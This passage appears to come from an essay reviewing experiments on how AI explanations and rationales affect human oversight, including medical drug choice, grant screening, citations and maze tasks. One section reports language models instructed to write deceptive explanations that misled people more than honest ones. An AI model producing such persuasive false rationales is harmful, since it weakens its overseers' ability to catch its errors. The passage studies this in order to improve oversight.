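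A larger experiment measured whether people followed a machine's instructions. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues put online participants in a simulated office. A robot first led them to a meeting room by a very roundabout route, to show them that it made mistakes. Then an emergency began, and a crowd ran one way while the robot pointed the other way and displayed a message.

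| The robot's message | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| "Excuse me, would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

Each group had about 60 people, four times as many as the small-favour groups in 1978. Adding the empty reason to the request increased compliance by only three points (95% range about −12 to +18). The reason about the exit doubled compliance. Nayyar and colleagues stress that even the empty reason doubled compliance from the 12% seen with a silent robot, but most of that increase came from the robot making a request. The silent-robot figure also comes from an earlier experiment, so the comparison is not randomised.

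This result suggests that people listen to reasons when a lot depends on the decision, or at least when they imagine that it does. But the message that persuaded them most gave them no good reason to choose the robot's exit over the crowd's, because the two exits were equally far away.

The content of explanations also matters when people are trying to learn. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had online workers practise chess puzzles with an assistant that recommended a move whenever they made a mistake. Some saw only the recommended move. Others also saw a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", or an actionable one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". They then solved test puzzles without help, scoring higher for using fewer moves and less time.

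| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

On the test, people who had seen actionable explanations did significantly better than those who had seen placebic ones, but not significantly better than those who had seen none. The scores come from only 208 of 371 attempts, because Shymanski and colleagues removed any that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes.

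The three groups reported similar satisfaction, which counts against the idea that any explanation pleases people more than none. The researchers had expected to confirm that idea, and they suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. The placebic group also did not rate its explanations as significantly less informative than the actionable group rated its own. A deployer that relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference in test scores.

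In a follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people given actionable explanations were again more accurate than people given placebic ones, and placebic explanations again did not improve performance over no explanation. Users were about equally satisfied with both kinds.

These results are about teaching. In the first study, the assistant always recommended the best move, so people had no errors to catch. The experiments show that people can take in and use the content of an explanation, which supports the first premise, but they don't test whether that content helps anyone reject bad advice.

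### When the readers are language models

The most detailed test of placebic rationales used two language models in place of human readers. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) collected all 2,730 judgments from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Neither model is recent by late-2026 standards.

A forecasting program predicted how much electricity a household near Paris would use each week. The language models turned the program's feature attributions into readable rationales. They then acted as judges, estimating how far off each prediction was and rating their own confidence from 1 to 5. In the placebic condition, the judge saw a rationale for a different week.

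| What the judge saw besides the data | Correct estimates | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The right rationale | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| A rationale for a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The rationales did not significantly improve accuracy, but the judges became more confident. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The increase with the right rationale was clear (p = 0.002), while the increase with the wrong week's rationale was borderline (p = 0.051). Another of their experiments also compared the right rationale with none and found a similar but non-significant increase in confidence, from 3.81 to 3.92.

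The wrong week's rationale also described figures that conflicted with the data in front of the judge. A careful reader should have become less confident, but the judges showed no sign of this.

In a separate experiment, the researchers corrupted some of the data so that the predictions became unreliable, and asked the judges to label each prediction reliable or unreliable. Each corrupted case had its own rationale, which presented the corrupted figures as though they made sense. If labelling a prediction unreliable counts as an override, the formulas for discernment and threshold apply too.

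| | Unreliable predictions flagged (H) | Reliable predictions flagged (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 30.0% | 5.0% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Rationale | 15.0% | 1.7% | 1.09 | 1.58 |

When given rationales, the judges caught half as many of the unreliable predictions, which Lukassen and colleagues describe as a reduced ability to flag them. But the judges also raised fewer false alarms, and their ability to tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones hardly changed. They had become less likely to flag predictions of either kind. This is one of the clearest examples of a compliance effect, though the judges were machines rather than people.

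Lukassen and colleagues suggest that people might be even more easily reassured, but their experiments can't show this, because language models may respond to a page of fluent text for reasons unrelated to haste or politeness. The results are more relevant to systems in which one language model checks another's work.

### Length and citations as cues

If people treat explanations as a cue, a longer explanation might reassure them more, as nine weak arguments did for the uninvolved students. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people tended to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic.

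But more text does not always help. Nayyar and colleagues also tested a longer message, in which the robot described the emergency and how it would find an unblocked exit. After reading it, 39% of people followed the robot, compared with 42% for the short message about the closest exit. People shown the longer message also took about seven seconds longer to get out. With a countdown on the screen, reading a long message uses up time needed to escape. A caseworker with a daily quota may not finish reading a long rationale either, though its length might still reassure her.

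Citations can work as a cue in the same way. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate how much they trusted the answers. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw citations taken at random from answers to other people's questions.

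People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers with relevant citations more than those with random ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The analysis of the number of citations treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person had given ten, so it probably overstates how certain the results are.

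People rarely looked at the citations. Each one was shown as a number in brackets, and its web address appeared only when someone moved the mouse over it, which people did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. For the other 90%, a relevant citation and a random one looked the same, so any extra trust in those answers came from the number in brackets. When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much (7.55 out of 10) as one with no citation (7.73).

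The people who checked also tended to trust the answers less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as doubt leading people to check, but seeing an irrelevant address could also have caused the doubt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a similar pattern. People who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations slightly more often (a correlation of 0.26) and used the underlying evidence less often. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

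If doubt makes people check, a citation that reassures the caseworker makes her less likely to open it. Ding and colleagues measured trust and did not plant wrong answers, so their experiment can't show whether citations make people miss more errors. *Trust Me on This* (2026) comes a little closer because it showed people pairs of sourced answers that differed in quality. The answer people trusted more was not always the better one.

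### A favour is not a factual claim

Letting a stranger go first at a copying machine is a favour, so the request has no correct answer, and five pages take the same time to copy whatever the stranger's reason is. The 1978 experiment could therefore measure whether people complied, but not whether they judged correctly. The caseworker has to decide whether the retired woman's income is over the limit, and her professional duty to get this right gives her a motive to check, which nobody has at a copying machine.

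When a person gives a reason, that is weak evidence that they have a good one, because people without a good reason often don't offer any. So it makes some sense to respond to the mere presence of a reason. But if a system attaches a rationale to every recommendation, the caseworker sees one whether the recommendation is right or wrong. The rationale's presence is therefore not evidence that the recommendation is right, and the chance of error stays at 20%.

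The caseworker also has less reason to pay attention than people at the copier who were asked for a large favour. They had to stand and wait if they agreed, whereas a wrongful refusal harms the retired woman, not the caseworker who accepts it. Accepting takes one click, while overriding means reopening the file and perhaps defending the decision to a supervisor. Langer and colleagues thought that people start paying attention when agreeing takes effort. For the caseworker, disagreeing takes more effort, so she may read a rationale mindlessly even when a great deal depends on it for someone else.

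## Explanations that make wrong recommendations more convincing

An empty reason shows the caseworker only that the system has given a reason, while a real rationale also gives her an argument for the recommendation. When the recommendation is wrong, that argument supports the wrong answer, so reading the rationale could lead her to accept the mistake.

The worry that explanations make wrong recommendations more convincing became central to research on explanations with *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021). In earlier studies in which explanations seemed to improve accuracy, the AI was usually better at the task than the people were, so simply accepting its answers would have raised their scores. This study instead used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. The tasks were to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and to answer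 logic questions from a law school admission test. People did better with the AI's help than alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Language models have since made it easy to attach a fluent argument to any recommendation, and several recent experiments have tested how such arguments affect people's decisions.

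### Medical students choosing a drug

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 257 medical students in China in the clinical years of their training. Each student read 15 cases and had to find the right drug among five, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The students first divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right. Then they saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, which was right in about 73% of cases, and divided the points again. About half of the students also saw a rationale for the recommendation. The more points students put on the right drug, the more they earned, and the more the researchers donated to patients.

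One of the patients was a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and abnormal blood fats. GPT-4o's rationale compared his cholesterol and triglycerides with their target levels, placed him in a very high-risk category, and argued for atorvastatin over fenofibrate. A student would need to know the prescribing guidelines well to find fault with an argument like this.

The table shows the average share of points that students finally put on the right drug.

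| | No explanation | Explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Both changes were statistically significant, though the second is less certain (the 95% range is about −8.0 to −1.8).

An undated draft of the study, Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports changes of +4.3 and −4.6 points. The 2025 figures look more reliable because they follow from the averages in the table and produce the net gain that the paper reports. The draft reports a net gain of 3.2 points, but its own figures imply 1.9. The draft is probably the earlier version. In it, the researchers predicted that explanations would do more harm when the advice was wrong than good when it was right, a prediction they dropped from the 2025 paper.

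The averages hide a large difference between students who started with the right drug and students who didn't.

| Student's first choice | AI's recommendation | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations helped most when the AI corrected a student's mistake, and did the most harm when the student had the right drug and the AI argued for another. A hospital most needs an overseer in the second case, because nobody else in the room knows that the AI is wrong. Even when the AI gave its recommendation without an explanation in that case, students left only 35.7% of the points on the drug that had been their first choice.

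Explanations also made students more confident in their answers. Khanna and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0.2, when a student spread points evenly across the drugs, to 1, when a student put all the points on one drug. When the AI was wrong, explanations raised the average from 0.840 to 0.886. The researchers suggest that a doctor with this added confidence would be less likely to order another test or ask for a second opinion. That seems plausible, but they did not test it.

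Some students saw a single recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. The researchers expected the probabilities to protect students from bad explanations, but when the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' scores by 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points without them. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations make people falsely certain even when the AI reports its uncertainty. But the 3.5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be chance. Probabilities may even have helped, since students who saw both probabilities and an explanation put 11.6% of their points on the right drug when the AI was wrong, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single drug with no explanation.

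### When a good rationale is no evidence

Khanna and colleagues explain their results with a model of how people should change their minds, based on Bayes' rule:

- New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

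Suppose a student thinks there is a 30% chance that drug B is right, which is odds of 0.43 to 1. The AI then recommends B. It recommends B 73% of the time when B is right, but only about 7% of the time when another drug is right, because its errors are spread over four wrong drugs. The likelihood ratio is about 10.8, which raises the odds to about 4.6 to 1, so the student should now be 82% sure of B.

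Next, the student reads the rationale. If the AI writes equally good rationales for right and wrong recommendations, a good rationale has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. The student should still be 82% sure.

But suppose the student thinks a rationale this well argued is twice as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one. The odds double to about 9.3 to 1, and the student becomes 90% sure. Confidence rises by the same amount whether B is right or wrong, so the increase helps if B is right and hurts if B is wrong.

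Khanna and colleagues write the extra weight as e^(λq), where q is how good the rationale seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how much that apparent quality sways the reader. A reader with a λ of 0 gives every rationale a weight of 1, which is the correct weight in the model. A reader with a higher λ moves further towards the AI's answer as the writing improves.

When a person explains an answer, both the fact that they can give a reason and the quality of that reason can be evidence that the answer is right. Khanna and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave richer explanations for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and listeners found the richer explanations more persuasive. People who don't know the answer tend to hesitate or stay vague, but a language model may not.

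The researchers also ran the model in reverse, to work out how accurate a student must have believed the AI to be. For example, a student who moves from 30% to 85% on the recommended drug is acting as if the AI were right 77% of the time. (Khanna and colleagues give 85% for this example, but their formula gives 77%.)

| Accuracy that students' changes of mind implied | No explanation | Explanation |
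|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

In a study by Khanna and colleagues, explanations increased students' overestimate of an AI's accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points. The AI was 73% accurate. Students treated it as 10.9 points more accurate than that without explanations and 15.2 points more accurate with them. Khanna and colleagues stress the larger figure in their summary.

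The model's weak point is its assumption that rationales are equally good for right and wrong answers. In the draft, the researchers report that the two kinds did not differ significantly in richness, but they judged richness by stylistic features such as hesitations and ways of addressing the reader. Two rationales can be equally fluent even if one misquotes a guideline, and for a pharmacologist who notices the misquotation, the likelihood ratio is far from 1. The argument therefore applies to readers who judge a rationale by how good it sounds, as the caseworker does whenever she doesn't know the rule or doesn't open the file.

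Khanna and colleagues go further and conclude that explanations impaired students' discernment. Their evidence is that explanations increased the size of students' changes of mind more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. That difference is smaller than its standard error, so it is weak evidence. Students probably also had less to change when the AI was right, because they would more often have already chosen the right drug. The results support a compliance effect much better than a loss of discernment.

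### Better on average, worse at catching errors

The most obvious objection to calling these explanations harmful is that students did better with them. The net gain depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, then:

- Net gain = 6.3 × *a* − 4.9 × (1 − *a*)

When the AI is 73% accurate, explanations add 4.6 points through the cases it gets right and subtract 1.3 through the cases it gets wrong, for a net gain of 3.3 points. The gain falls to zero when the AI's accuracy, *a*, is 4.9 / 11.2, or about 44%. Both effects are estimates, so the true break-even point could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 60%.

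Few hospitals would use an AI that inaccurate. The students scored 61.7% on a similar test without any help, so an AI at the break-even point would do worse than they did. If the two effects stay about the same size at other levels of accuracy, explanations will raise the average for almost any AI worth using.

However, like the caseworker, the students did worse than the AI would have done alone. They put about 68% of their points on the right drug without explanations and about 71% with them, while GPT-4o's recommendations were right 73% of the time.

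An overseer is there to catch the 27% of cases where the AI is wrong, and explanations made students worse at that. With these figures, explanations do more harm than good if a point lost when the AI is wrong matters more than about 3.5 times as much as a point gained when it is right. That could be true if the AI's errors include dangerous drugs and the students' errors are mostly second-best choices.

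So explanations can help people make better decisions and still be a poor means of oversight. A benefits office might reasonably want explanations that help a caseworker correct her own mistakes, but it should check how many of the system's mistakes she still catches before counting her as a safeguard against them.

### Screening proposals for a health challenge

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested rationales on people doing real work. MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, had to screen 48 proposals for its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. The researchers recruited 228 people to decide which proposals should advance. Screeners made some decisions alone. For the others, GPT-4 recommended passing or failing the proposal, either with or without a rationale. Each screener worked under two of these three conditions, and the group made 3,002 decisions in total.

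Lane, Boussioux and colleagues have changed their conclusions since their first draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), which mainly reported how often screeners followed the AI. Screeners were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal when they had AI help, with or without a rationale. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on objective criteria, seeing a rationale made no significant difference to how often screeners followed it. When it failed one on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgment, screeners who saw a rationale followed it 12 points more often.

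In the next version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues found that screeners made better decisions with AI help than alone, whether or not it included rationales. Adding rationales made screeners comply more but did not further improve their decisions.

In the 2025 version of Lane and colleagues' work, a rationale seemed to add nothing to a useful recommendation. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the 2026 revision, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, so adding a rationale now seems to cancel the benefit.

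Rationales did the most damage when GPT-4 recommended rejection. They made screeners especially likely to agree, and screeners rejected more proposals that an expert panel thought should advance. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary on a consultancy's blog, adds that screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with or without rationales, compared with 54% when they worked alone. If that is right, rationales changed which recommendations people agreed with but hardly changed how often they agreed overall, so a deployer that tracked only the overall agreement rate would have missed the harm.

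It also matters for the caseworker whether the errors are wrong approvals or wrong refusals. Someone who rejects a proposal has no further work to do on it and is unlikely to hear about it again. The same is true of a caseworker who wrongly refuses benefits, unless the claimant appeals. If rationales are most persuasive when they argue for refusal, people like the retired woman with the taxi fares would be harmed.

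Lane and colleagues also changed their account of why this happened. In the 2024 draft, they used mouse clicks to measure how closely screeners engaged with the AI's advice. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they saw a rationale, which the researchers took as a sign of scrutiny. In the revision, they argue that rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which a person rightly rejects the AI's advice, because people read the rationale instead of checking for themselves. Both accounts could be true. Screeners weren't randomly assigned to click more, so those who did may just have been people who already had doubts and went looking for reasons to disagree.

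Okoone reports that four human experts provided the benchmark, so an "error" in this experiment is a disagreement with their judgment, not with the proposal's eventual outcome. Panels can be wrong about new ideas, particularly unusual ones.

### Does more persuasive writing do more harm?

If the quality of a rationale sways people, a more persuasive one should sway them more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* with 320 people recruited online. Half judged whether people in old census data earned more than a certain amount, and half judged whether secondary-school students had passed a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw a rationale, which GPT-4o had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely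 persuasive style.

The researchers registered their predictions in advance. They expected that more persuasive rationales would make people rely on the AI more and answer less accurately. Neither prediction held up fully:

- Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44).
- Reliance, the share of predictions that people followed, did differ (p = 0.03), but it did not keep rising with persuasion. The only clear difference was between people who saw neutral rationales and people who saw none. Reliance tapered off with the extremely persuasive style, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.
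- People's confidence matched their accuracy about equally well in every group.

People followed a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate, which is odd. Marusich and colleagues looked for the reason in analyses they had not planned in advance. Reliance on wrong predictions seemed to rise at least as much as reliance on right ones, which would cancel the benefit. People also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive rationales. Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy when they saw persuasive rationales (37 of 160) than neutral ones or none (49 of 160), although the difference was not significant.

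These exploratory results fit what Khanna and colleagues found, but they are tentative. Conditions in the experiment were also more favorable than in most workplaces, because participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, whereas the caseworker rarely learns that a claim she refused should have been paid.

Another research team has already toned down a similar claim. In "The Persuasion Paradox", Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues found that people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave fluent explanations and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that its answer was right, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). Their August 2026 revision has a new title and no longer uses the word "persuasion". The percentages are the same, but the differences between the four kinds of help tested were not quite significant (p = 0.055).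 The team now concludes that no single kind of help works best for every task.

The experiment can't rule out chance as the cause of the 21-point gap (p = 0.055), but it doesn't show that explanations are harmless either. A gap that large would be very important if it were real.

### Explanations written to deceive

In the experiments described so far, the AI argued for the answer it had given. Someone could also instruct a model to argue for an answer it has reason to think is false. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models*, studied this with 1,192 people, who judged whether statements such as news headlines were true. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. They also misled people more than wrong verdicts without explanations did.

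People found explanations less credible when the argument was invalid, meaning that the conclusion did not follow from the reasons. This gave them some protection from being misled. Suppose the caseworker reads, "She receives a pension, so she has no medical costs." The caseworker can reject this without opening the file, because people who receive pensions can still have medical costs.

A valid argument can still have a false premise: "Only claimants under 60 may deduct travel costs. She is 67. Therefore she has no deductible travel costs." The conclusion follows from the premises, but the real rule is the reverse. To catch the error, a caseworker has to know the rule or look it up. Training caseworkers to spot faulty logic would help only when the logic is faulty, and a capable language model can easily avoid that.

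A provider has little reason to deceive its customers' staff this way, so the experiment is more relevant to misinformation than to a benefits office. But it also shows the effect of giving a false conclusion the best available argument, and a language model that has simply misread a bank statement can produce much the same text.

### Experts and newer models

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers, and experienced professionals might be harder to mislead. The limited evidence on this is not very reassuring. In their 2024 draft, Lane and colleagues found similar effects for the 72 screeners they classed as experts and the other 156. However, the "experts" were people who worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, which doesn't guarantee expertise in health. Researchers have also tested primary care doctors on images of skin, and Digital Health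 Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that explanations sometimes did more harm than good.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, a task in their own field. The practitioners had to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. At four points in the analysis, they had to choose between two defensible methods. Without their knowledge, a coin flip decided which method the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

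Participants chose the agent's preferred method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half felt the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

This was not overreliance as defined here, because both methods were defensible and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Every practitioner also heard an argument, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the suggestion. Still, the result makes it unlikely that specialists are immune to a well-argued recommendation. It also suggests that asking overseers why they agreed with the AI is a poor way to tell whether they thought for themselves, since they may sincerely offer the AI's reasons as their own.

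Another limitation is that Khanna, Lane, Marusich and their colleagues all used older language models, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Marusich and colleagues generated rationales with newer models and compared the texts. They found no reason to expect very different results, but they did not repeat the experiment with people.

Newer models are more accurate, which raises the average benefit of explanations. At 95% accuracy, the formula for the net gain gives 5.7 points instead of 3.3. This is probably too high, because people who know that an AI is nearly always right will accept most of its advice without an explanation, leaving less to gain. There would be fewer errors, but they would be no easier to catch. If students behaved as they did in the experiment, and 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, they would correct about seven of the 50 without explanations and about five with them. The remaining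 errors are also likely to be subtler, and newer models may produce more persuasive explanations for them, especially if their training rewards persuasion.

### Showing explanations selectively

If explanations help with right recommendations and hurt with wrong ones, a system could show them only when they are likely to help. Khanna and colleagues propose either explaining a recommendation only when the AI's stated confidence is above 85%, or showing explanations only to people with below-average skill, who have more mistakes for the AI to correct. They calculate that either policy would beat explaining everything, and they criticise laws that, as they read them, require explanations in all cases.

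Their calculation appears to contain a mistake. They credit the skill-based policy with a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for explaining everything. But 4.7 points is the average gain among the less skilled students, who are only half of the students. The other half would see no explanations and gain nothing, so the average across all students would be about 2.4 points. The confidence-based policy seems to have the same problem, because it covers only 52% of cases.

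| Policy | Share of decisions with explanations | Gain as reported | Gain across all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain everything | 100% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Explain confident recommendations | 52% | 4.4 points | About 2.3 points |
| Explain to less skilled students | 50% | 4.7 points | About 2.4 points |

On these figures, explaining everything produces the best average. (The paper also values each policy in dollars, but its own formula gives amounts 100 times larger than the ones it reports.)

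A narrower policy, withholding explanations only from the more skilled students who were unsure of their first answers, might raise the overall average slightly. These students lost 12.4 points from explanations of wrong advice and gained only 3.6 from explanations of right advice, for a net loss of 0.7 points. But the researchers identified this group by dividing up their data in an exploratory analysis, and a loss that small could be due to chance. A hospital would also have to know in each case which of its doctors were both skilled and unsure.

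Using confidence to choose which recommendations to explain would have worked poorly with GPT-4o, because its confidence barely predicted whether it was right. It was right 74.4% of the time when its confidence was above the cut-off and 73.4% of the time overall, so about a quarter of the explained recommendations would still have been wrong. The method could work much better with a system whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

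In an experiment in *From Text to Trust* (2025), a language model commented on how each feature of a case might have contributed to the AI's recommendation. These comments did not significantly improve people's decisions, whether they appeared one at a time or all at once. The researchers then tried an adaptive version that chooses which analysis to show people in each case.

An organization can withhold a rationale from the overseer and still keep it on record. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that explanations also help auditors look for bias and help people appeal. A benefits office could store the rationale for refusing the retired woman benefits, and give her the reasons, without showing it to the caseworker before the decision.

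The ideal policy would hide the explanations of wrong recommendations. The main obstacle is that nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong. A provider that could reliably identify them would do better to warn the caseworker that they were probably wrong.

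## Explanations that let an overseer check the answer

Even if a provider can't tell which recommendations are wrong, it can try to give the caseworker a quick way to find out. A checkable explanation lets the overseer test the answer against the case with less effort than it would take to solve the case from scratch.

An explanation fails this definition if the caseworker can confirm every word of it and still not know whether the claimant qualifies. It also fails if confirming it takes her as long as deciding the claim herself, because she might as well have ignored it.

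### A maze, a quotation and a loan refusal

Suppose an AI says which of four exits leads out of a maze and draws a path to it. Anyone can check the answer by following the path. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right. In a large maze, this check takes far less time than searching the corridors. If the path crosses a wall, the person knows not to trust the answer but still has to find the right exit.

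Now suppose the benefits system recommends letting the retired woman deduct her taxi fares, and it quotes and links to the sentence in California's rules that allows this. The caseworker can confirm that the sentence is there and compare it with the woman's age and receipts, which is much quicker than searching a long manual. But checking a quotation is less conclusive than checking a path, because the next paragraph may contain an exception. And if the rules fit on a single page, the quotation would save the caseworker little time.

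Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan and lists the features that weighed most: a short time in the current job, then existing debts, then income. The loan officer can confirm that these details match the application form, but that doesn't show that the applicant would fail to repay. To judge the refusal, the officer would still have to assess the whole application, so the list is not an explanation that lets them check the answer.

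Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, also point out that an overseer can't verify a loan recommendation from the applicant's file. Two applicants with identical details may get the same recommendation, and one may repay while the other defaults.

A list of features can still expose an obvious fault. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark on the scan outside the lung. If the bank's list began with the applicant's phone number, the officer would have good reason to doubt the refusal. Most errors are harder to spot this way, because a system can reach a wrong answer for a reason that sounds sensible.

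Two explanations can have the same format and still differ in whether they let a reader check the answer. Fok and Weld compare two that each highlight a passage of text. In the first, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights "Ulm" in a trusted biography, which is enough to verify the answer. In the second, an AI labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible, which the reader discovers only by reading the rest.

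### Five experiments with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people overrely on AI less when its answers are easier to check. Across five studies, 731 online workers solved mazes that each had four possible exits and came with a suggestion from a simulated AI. Easy mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot (83.5%), so nobody could do well just by deferring to it.

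People first practised with feedback, then worked through the test mazes without it. Some saw only the exit the AI suggested. Others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions ("left, left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path always went through a wall.

The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions. The table gives the paper's effects, which appear to be in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). The last column converts each effect into the number by which it divided the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion.

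| Comparison | Reduction in log-odds (95% range) | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation, easy mazes | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
| The same, medium mazes | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| The same, hard mazes | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
| The same, hard mazes, repeated with cash bonuses | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 11.8 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions, hard mazes | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
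| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent, hard mazes | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |

An effect of 1.74 is large. Someone who would have accepted half of the wrong suggestions on hard mazes would accept only about 15% with the highlighted path. People were also more accurate overall on hard mazes when they saw the path, so they had not simply become more suspicious of every suggestion. (The researchers had not planned the accuracy analysis in advance.)

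Written directions contain the same information as a highlighted path, but the reader has to trace each step on the maze. They worked no better than no explanation. A rationale that lists several figures from different documents may help the caseworker just as little, since she would have to trace each figure to its source.

The researchers then made mistakes even easier to see by turning the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw it, with about three wrong suggestions each. In practice, a system that could mark its own mistakes would not need an overseer to find them.

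Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. The evidence that ease of checking matters is good, since highlighted paths clearly reduced overreliance more than written directions did on both medium and hard mazes. The evidence that difficulty matters is weaker. Highlighted paths had a significant effect on hard mazes and no significant effect on easy ones, but the estimate for easy mazes is so imprecise that the two effects may not differ. People also rarely accepted wrong suggestions on easy mazes, so there was little overreliance to reduce.

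### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results with a cost-benefit model. In this model, overreliance is a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. A person can accept the AI's answer, which takes no effort but risks an error, or engage with the task by checking the answer or solving the problem alone. They pick whichever seems most worthwhile, perhaps without being aware of it. The paper describes this in words, but a simple version looks like this:

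- Check if: chance of catching an error × value of catching it > cost of checking

Suppose the caseworker would spend up to 15 minutes to avoid one wrong decision. The system is wrong on 20% of claims, so a check that catches every error is worth 3 minutes per claim (20% of 15). If deciding a claim afresh takes 10 minutes, she will accept the recommendation instead. An explanation that cuts the time to 8 minutes won't change that, but with one that cuts it to 2 minutes, she will check every claim.

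This could explain why so many experiments found no benefit from explanations. An explanation can make checking easier and still have no effect if checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier studies mostly used tasks that people could do easily alone, or explanations that took about as much effort as the task.

The model also implies that as a system becomes more accurate, a check has to be quicker for people to keep doing it. If the system becomes right on 95% of claims, the same check is worth only 45 seconds to the caseworker, so she will stop doing the 2-minute check. Instead of making the check quicker, a deployer could raise the value of catching errors, as the 50-cent bonus did.

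In a fifth study, the researchers estimated how much people valued explanations by offering them a choice between a reward of 100 credits without an explanation and a smaller reward with one. People valued highlighted paths about 19 credits more than written directions, and valued the paths about 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones. As the model predicts, they were willing to give up more credits for the explanations that had done more to reduce overreliance.

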